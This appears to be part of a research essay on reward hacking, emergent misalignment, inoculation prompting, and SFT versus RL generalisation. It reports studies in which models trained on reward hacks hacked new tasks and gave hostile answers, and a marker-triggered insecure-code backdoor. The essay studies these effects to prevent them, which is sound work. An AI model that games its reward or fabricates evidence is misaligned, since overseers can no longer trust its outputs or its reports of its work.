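Supervised training on harmless reward hacks can affect a model's other behaviour, as Mia Taylor and colleagues found with the examples they collected in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on that dataset, and the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at an appreciable rate. Training on very similar examples without the hacks did not have this effect. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour emergent misalignment, and first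 observed it in models trained to write insecure code.

The effect varies between models and datasets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, and neither did a version trained without hacks. But the version trained on hacks showed more activity in an internal feature that the paper associates with a toxic persona.

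There is broader evidence that models trained on one kind of hack go on to use others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses 8,993 model-written tasks, each with a program that detects a successful hack. Human reviewers found that 88% of the hackable tasks reliably worked as intended. Training on hacks that did minor harm greatly increased hacking on tasks where the harm was more serious. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports similar results in several settings, including some where the model learned to hack through reward optimisation.

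One would expect a model that acts as if its goal were a high score to hack new tasks too, but not to express hostile opinions about humanity, which earn no score. Those opinions fit better with a change in the character that the model plays.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting is a remedy that changes only the prompts. The developer prompts for the unwanted trait in the training examples, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves that instruction out when using the model. It is a form of conditioning, like the "good" and "bad" tokens that Korbak and colleagues used, except that the label is an ordinary sentence the model can already interpret. If some of the refund letters contain forged evidence, the developer could put "You are willing to fabricate evidence" before every letter in training.

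Tan and colleagues first tried adding an instruction during training on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, GPT-4.1 learned to use both Spanish and capitals. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. After training with an instruction about capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

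The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change everywhere. This is consistent with maximum likelihood fine-tuning, which pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the push on its score falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

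The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacks and a set of unpopular artistic tastes, while the models kept the narrow habits. The controls show that the instruction's meaning matters. For insecure code, an instruction about subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention errors failed. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a special marker and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. An instruction that mentioned an unusual token, without naming it, largely stopped the marker from triggering misaligned answers.

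In a separate paper with the same main title (*Inoculation Prompting*), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on four kinds of flawed data, generally with at least five training runs per condition. Instructions describing the flaw worked much better than unrelated ones such as "Answer in English". The researchers also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

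| Model | Unwanted behaviour in the data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Special-casing the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with the user's answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Toxic replies in arguments | 0.69 |

One result doesn't fit the simple explanation. Before Wichers and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on hacks, none of their instructions made it hack, yet the instructions reduced hacking after training. The instructions may have raised the probability of hacks too little to show up in samples, or the model may have learned during training to connect the instruction with the hacks.

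The wording of an inoculation instruction can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common inoculation instructions often fail to produce the unwanted trait in emergent-misalignment experiments, possibly because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better, but the paper proposes replacing instructions with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network.

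Azarbal and colleagues' experiment is nearly the reverse of inoculation. They generated text under a bad instruction, then removed the instruction for training, so the model learned to show traces of the trait without being asked. When they trained on hacks and kept the instruction, the model hacked only about as much as one trained on honest solutions with the instruction removed.

In the terms of the previous section, inoculation is meant to keep a goal in the prompt and out of the model's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't erase the trait. Tan and colleagues brought back misaligned answers with a system prompt about the security of the model's code, although no such prompt had appeared in training. These inoculation results all come from supervised training, so they don't establish that inoculation works as well when a model learns from its own attempts.

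### Supervised training and the model's own attempts

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on two tasks and then tested it with changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

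Reinforcement learning, using PPO, started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows performance under the new rules, measured as the percentage of games solved in the card game and the percentage of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
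| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to come from a habit that overrode the instructions. A model that keeps answering "north" would get nearly every step wrong even if it understood the route. The gains from reinforcement learning are smaller than the losses from supervised fine-tuning, especially in navigation, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can create rigid habits than that reinforcement learning creates a flexible goal.

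The two methods also used different data. The reinforcement learning model trained on its own attempts and could revise them after feedback from a checking program. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the data and proposes filtering the supervised examples to close the generalization gap in models that handle images and text.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised training improved performance on the new task but substantially weakened older abilities.

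In a further comparison on the science questions, the source of the training answers mattered more than the use of negative weights. GRPO learns from the model's own answers and gives below-average ones negative weights. Filtering, which samples the model's own answers and trains only on the correct ones, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from fixed examples of good and bad answers, behaved like ordinary supervised training.

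Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by the distance from the original model. Of all distributions that produce only rewarded outputs, the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that was sampled. Filtering the angry letters out of the first shop's archive gives a divergence of 1.20 from the archive. A set of outside examples split evenly between polite and documented letters also contains no angry ones, but its divergence is 1.50.

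In a small experiment with handwritten digits, divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models the figure was 71%. Both figures use KL(p‖m), where p is the original model, while the argument about filtering concerns KL(m‖p). When the researchers chose the digit labels that minimised the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

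This complicates Schulman's suggestion that reinforcing a model's own samples makes it more goal-directed, because such training changed the model less in these experiments. But forgetting isn't a measure of goals in any of the three senses, and a small change in a model's outputs could still include a new tendency to pursue outcomes.

### An experiment that varies only the weights

None of the studies cited here changes only the weights and then tests the model in situations where its old behaviour stops working. Inoculation keeps the responses fixed but changes the prompts. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, models that learn from their own answers soon have different training data. Earlier, Korbak and colleagues trained on the same text with different objectives, and Lee and colleagues applied different weights to the same robot paths. Both studies measured performance, not which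 rule a model had learned.

A suitable design could use the refund letters. The archive would contain several replies to every complaint, so that the network couldn't memorise a single reply for each. In most cases, enclosing evidence would earn a refund of 2. In a small share of complaints, the shop would announce that it pays only customers who book an inspection. Half of these customers would book one and receive 2, and the other half would enclose evidence anyway and receive nothing.

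When attaching a receipt no longer gets the money, an exact unweighted model books an inspection half the time. At β = 0.5, a successful booking has a weight of 54.6 and a useless receipt has a weight of 1, so the weighted model books 98% of the time. Weighting can therefore remove examples of following a habit after it has stopped working. If the archive contains no such cases, "attach the evidence" and "get the money" always lead to the same action, and the weights do not directly favour either goal. The experiment should include archives with 0%, 2% and 20% of these cases.

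For each archive, the researchers would train four versions of the same starting model, with the same number of updates:

- one with equal weights;
- one with exponential weights at β = 0.5;
- one with those same weights shuffled among the replies to each complaint, which keeps the effective sample size but breaks the link with refunds;
- one with equal weights on a new archive drawn from the tilted distribution.

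The test would use rules that do not appear in any of the archives, such as a requirement to telephone first. The researchers would also repeat the two checks from the previous section, in which they ask each model directly to arrange a call and give it customers who want only an apology.

If the exponential weights improved adaptation to new rules and the shuffled ones didn't, the improvement would come from the weights' link with reward. If the model trained on the new archive adapted as well as the exponentially weighted one, the tilted distribution would be enough to explain the improvement, with no further effect from weighting itself. About 385 test complaints per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. That calculation ignores differences between training runs, so each version would need several runs with different random seeds.
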